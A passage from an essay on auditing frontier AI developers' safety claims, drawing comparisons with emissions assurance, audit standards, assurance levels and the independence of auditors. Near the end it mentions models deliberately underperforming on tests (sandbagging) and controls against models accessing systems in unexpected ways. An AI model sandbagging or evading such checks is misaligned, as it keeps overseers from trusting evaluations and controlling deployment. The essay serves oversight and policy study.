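| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers | Mainly the developer's own safety framework, on topics the law lists |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | State working groups on audit standards, and a register of AI auditors | Standards and procedures for auditors, still to be written |
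| Virginia, HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | None |

California and Virginia have started with the questions of who may audit AI developers and how. Sustainability assurance developed in the same order, before its reporting criteria had matured. The Transparency Coalition considers only one framework for managing AI risk generally recognised. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in 2023, and it is voluntary.

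The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards. Crowell & Moring's lawyers warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Practitioners also could not presume that such standards are suitable, because six competitors drafting rules in private would not count as an open process.

### Safety frameworks as criteria

Until shared standards exist, the obvious criteria are companies' safety frameworks, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company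 that adopted the best practice in any of the frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Its scores reflect only what companies promised in their frameworks, so they leave out unpublished procedures, however good, and don't show whether companies kept their promises. The scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the third-placed framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

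A practitioner would learn more from the detailed findings, several of which point to problems with suitability:

- Many commitments are too vague to be reliable criteria. Companies "may consider" a step or take it "as appropriate", and most set thresholds such as "meaningful uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, without specifying how much is meaningful.
- Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on how often they test their models. A claim to have run every required test means little if the framework doesn't specify when a test is required.
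- OpenAI and Anthropic could take competitors' practices into account when judging whether their own safeguards were adequate. Such a standard can become easier to meet because a rival has been careless, which is hard to reconcile with neutrality.

Companies were clearest about how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on this. Practitioners therefore have firmer criteria for assessing how companies make these decisions than for assessing the danger the decisions are meant to control.

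### A claim about tests

Suppose a developer releases a model on 3 November 2026 and announces, "We ran every evaluation our framework requires before release." An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. Version 2.1 of the developer's framework lists twelve evaluations: five on biological and chemical weapons, five on cyberattacks and two on acting without human control. The developer must run each one on the version of the model it will release.

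For this claim, the framework is probably suitable. Two practitioners with the same records would reach the same count, and readers can look up the list, even if the company keeps the test questions secret for safety. Neutrality is the weak point, because the company chose the tests and may have chosen easy ones. ISAE 3000 would work as the assurance standard.

A practitioner giving limited assurance might interview the head of testing and compare the twelve result summaries with the list in the framework. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would also obtain the computer logs for each test and check that the model tested was the model released. Suppose the company ran two of the cyberattack tests on 20 October, trained the model for another week and did not repeat them. Only ten tests would meet the requirement, but the summaries would look complete, so a practitioner giving limited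 assurance, who had not seen the logs, could easily miss the problem.

The company cannot fix this by running the two tests now, because it has already released the model. It has to correct the statement or accept a qualified conclusion. Percentages don't help much in judging materiality here. Two missing tests out of twelve is 17%, but a single missing test on biological weapons would probably be material by itself.

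If the logs show no such problem, the practitioner could write one of these conclusions:

| Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|
| "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's statement that it ran every evaluation required by version 2.1 of its safety framework before releasing the model on 3 November 2026 is materially misstated." | "In our opinion, the company's statement that it ran every evaluation required by version 2.1 of its safety framework before releasing the model on 3 November 2026 is correct in all material respects." |

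Neither conclusion covers the test results. The company could have run all twelve tests, got alarming results and released the model anyway, and its statement would still be true. It would help if the company also stated that it had followed the framework's rules for deciding on release, which a practitioner could check against sign-offs and minutes.

### Reviewing compliance with a framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own framework. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews. Stelling and her colleagues note that Anthropic limited its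 reviews to whether it had followed procedures.

Real frameworks are rarely as specific as the one with twelve listed tests, so a reviewer has to turn broad commitments into something they can check. One option is to grade the commitments as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Another is to break each objective into controls. Homewood and colleagues suggest five yes-or-no controls for the objective that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) stays accurate after release, including two named staff who monitor the case and a quarterly review of threats. A third option is to grade how mature each process is, on a scale from improvised to continuously improving.

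Controls make the review more consistent, but a company could get five "yes" answers even if its safety case were wrong. Michael Power's objection to auditing control systems applies here too.

The paper describes a "minimalist" and a "comprehensive" version of a review. In the minimalist version, a large accountancy firm grades the commitments using documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. Readers would get no written conclusion, so this would not count as assurance under the IAASB's definition. In the comprehensive version, accountants and AI specialists interview staff, inspect system logs and test models every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions, such as releases, until it complies in key areas.

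Getting candid answers from employees could be harder than in emissions work. Homewood and colleagues expect some to withhold information because they fear retaliation, legal consequences or the loss of well-paid jobs. A clerk who enters gas bills in a spreadsheet risks less by answering a practitioner's questions than an engineer who thinks a release was rushed.

### A claim about risk

"Catastrophic risk from this model is low" has the same fault as the brewery's claim to be aligned with net zero, because it comes without criteria. The company's framework is unlikely to supply them. Stelling and her colleagues found no company that expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Before a practitioner could attest the claim, the company would have to define at least:

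- the event that counts as a catastrophe
- the probability that counts as low, and over what period
- the system, meaning which version of the model, with which safeguards, and whether employees' use of it inside the company counts
- the comparison, meaning whether the claim covers all the risk or only what the model adds to existing tools
- the method for getting from test results to a probability, and for disclosing how uncertain that probability is

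Whether a risk counts as low can depend on how the developer defines the harm. xAI's framework sets a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose "low" means less than 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of contributing to an attack that kills several hundred people and a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of contributing to one that kills thousands. Ignoring financial damage, the model's risk is too high to count as low under xAI's definition, but it is low under OpenAI's.

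The method is the hardest item on the list. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get the model to help with a weapon, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the upper limit on the chance of success is about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The tests are therefore compatible with about 100 successes in 100,000 attempts after release. Real attackers may also be more skilled or persistent than the testers, and nobody knows how many successes would lead to an attack.

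A company could publish a method anyway, and a practitioner could check that the company followed it, used the right data and disclosed the uncertainty. The practitioner would then conclude that the estimate complies with the method. But the method would fail the reliability test if two competent teams could apply it and get answers a hundred times apart, so someone would first have to show that separate teams reach similar estimates.

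In the meantime, the company could make a narrower statement, such as "The model scored below our framework's threshold on all five biological weapons tests." A practitioner can test that statement if the threshold is a number, but few thresholds are. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds for risk.

### Four levels of AI assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a broader kind of audit. The auditor would verify a developer's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. The authors define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and estimate their costs "with very high uncertainty":

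| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
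| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

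The main difference between the levels is how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept its statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they reproduce some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use, but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 should reveal most of what a company conceals, including large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties and should work even if the company is determined to cheat.

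A practitioner giving reasonable assurance on the twelve tests would need the kind of logs available at AAL-2. OpenAI's four assessors will have access to unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, but each has a narrow question to answer, whereas Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who checks only the best-known product could miss a riskier model that staff use internally, much as an emissions boundary can leave out a foundry.

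In accounting, "limited assurance" describes how much risk remains of reaching a wrong conclusion about a statement judged against suitable criteria. In the AAL scheme, it describes an audit that is short, has narrow access and relies considerably on trust. A typical AAL-1 finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This sounds like an accountant's "nothing has come to our attention", but it is based on the auditor's own experiments, and the company may not have made a statement for the auditor to check.

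Accountants also have firmer rules about evidence, even for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Accountants must consider deliberate deception when they give reasonable assurance, whereas the AAL scheme mostly leaves it to the two highest levels.

The two approaches also differ on who chooses the criteria. Brundage et al. want auditors to be able to define their own metrics instead of merely validating the company's, which ethics rules forbid assurance practitioners to do. Letting the auditor choose prevents the company from setting the criteria it is judged by, but the result then depends on which auditor the company hires. AI auditors should therefore explain in their reports which meaning of "limited" they use.

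### What AI audits share with early emissions assurance

AI developers can rewrite the criteria for their own safety claims, as companies with home-made ESG measures could. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, also argues that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

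"We complied with our framework" could have been true both before and after that change, although it would have referred to different promises. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A practitioner therefore has to name the version, and readers who follow a company from year to year have to compare the texts. AI developers have no equivalent of the GHG Protocol's base-year recalculation, so they don't have to restate last year's compliance under this year's framework.

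By the IAASB's standards, Anthropic's revision might well be acceptable, since the company disclosed the change and gave reasons for it. The revision also strengthened some parts of the policy while weakening others, since the new version has sections on risk reports and their external review. Stelling and her colleagues describe a more worrying case at xAI. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results in cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

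Companies also choose their auditors and control access to their models. METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR deserves credit for telling readers, but an emissions practitioner who let the client's press office approve a conclusion would struggle to claim independence. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and her colleagues scored commits the company to letting outside evaluators publish without interference.

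Some remedies have been adopted or proposed. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Brundage et al. suggest disclosing financial ties, setting cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, at AAL-3, having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord, suggested in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while the government retained the ability to verify compliance.

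Expertise is also scarce. Homewood and colleagues rate the largest accountancy firms high on compliance work and low on AI, while evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but have no experience of compliance reviews. Pairing the two kinds of firm would help, but the same few specialists already test models for the developers, and a firm that wants to keep that work has a reason to be lenient. Specialists are also helping to design the audits. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four assessors that OpenAI hired, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

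### Where the comparison breaks down

AI safety claims lack a common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Although the boiler manufacturer's lowest and highest possible totals are far apart, anyone with the company's records could convert one into the other. There is no way to convert a model's score on a cyberattack test into expected deaths or dollars. The lack of a unit also makes it harder to find out whether audits work. Researchers could compare emissions figures with predictions based on companies' output, but no such prediction exists for the danger of a model.

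Models also change much faster than factories. An emissions figure for 2026 still describes 2026 when the practitioner signs the report the following spring. Brundage and his co-authors warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company may retrain the model, relax a filter or connect it to a new tool. They want audit conclusions to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. The claim about the twelve tests does not have this problem because it describes a past event, but a conclusion about the model's current behavior would need continuous monitoring to stay valid.

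Tests may also be poor evidence of how a model will behave once people use it. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score. It may also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, whereas a gas meter gives the same reading whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Testers may also lack the skill to bring out what a model can do. METR's measurement of how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the results. A practitioner could confirm that a company had recorded such a score correctly, but this would not make the test better evidence of how the model will behave.

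Secrecy and the small number of developers also make outside judgement harder. Only 12 frameworks have been published, most of them vague, so a practitioner has little common practice to judge a company's definitions against. Details of weapons-related tests can themselves be dangerous, and giving reviewers access to models and security systems creates new ways for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues point to nuclear power, where peer review results are confidential and a plant may disclose only that a review took place. Boards and regulators could receive the full report and the public a summary, but then most readers would have to trust the reviewer.

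### Audits now or better measurement first

Brundage and his co-authors argue that outside scrutiny of AI should not wait for a catastrophe. They note that the United States made approval of new drugs compulsory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. There is already some evidence that outside scrutiny of AI helps, since British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The prospect of a review may also change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit.

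Developers are among those who have expressed doubts about measurement. Cohere left radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks out of its framework because, it said, studies of them lacked mature methods. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and did not define an acceptable level of risk for them. Stelling and her colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' internal use than as a means of holding companies to account. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's 2025 AI safety law, that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

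The Carnegie paper favours the law's answer to this dilemma. California lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a company's own framework, although Stelling and her colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a breach. Compliance reviews could help clarify this, but fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vaguer ones.

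The developers' objection is a good reason not to attest that risk is low. It is also convenient, because a company that calls a risk unmeasurable avoids being tested on it. But the objection does not apply to much of what an auditor could do today. An auditor could compare test logs with a published list, or a release decision with the rules for making it, without a theory of catastrophic risk. Emissions assurance improved the figures it covered, for example by finding missing invoices, long before the measurement rules were good.

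Starting assurance early carries a risk that better logs would not remove. A developer could publish an auditor's clean conclusion about its procedures next to an unassured claim that its model is safe, much like greenwashing in which the misleading claim falls outside the scope of the assurance. An audit report should therefore state prominently that it gives no conclusion on how dangerous the model is, and the auditor should object if the company's announcement implies otherwise.

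How useful the accord's auditors are will depend largely on how the six companies word their minimum standards in January. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes controls to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". If a standard merely repeats that phrase, an auditor cannot tell which accesses were unexpected and should decline to give a conclusion. If it requires the company to list the systems each model may use, record every attempt to use others and have a person review each attempt within a day, an auditor can check the records.
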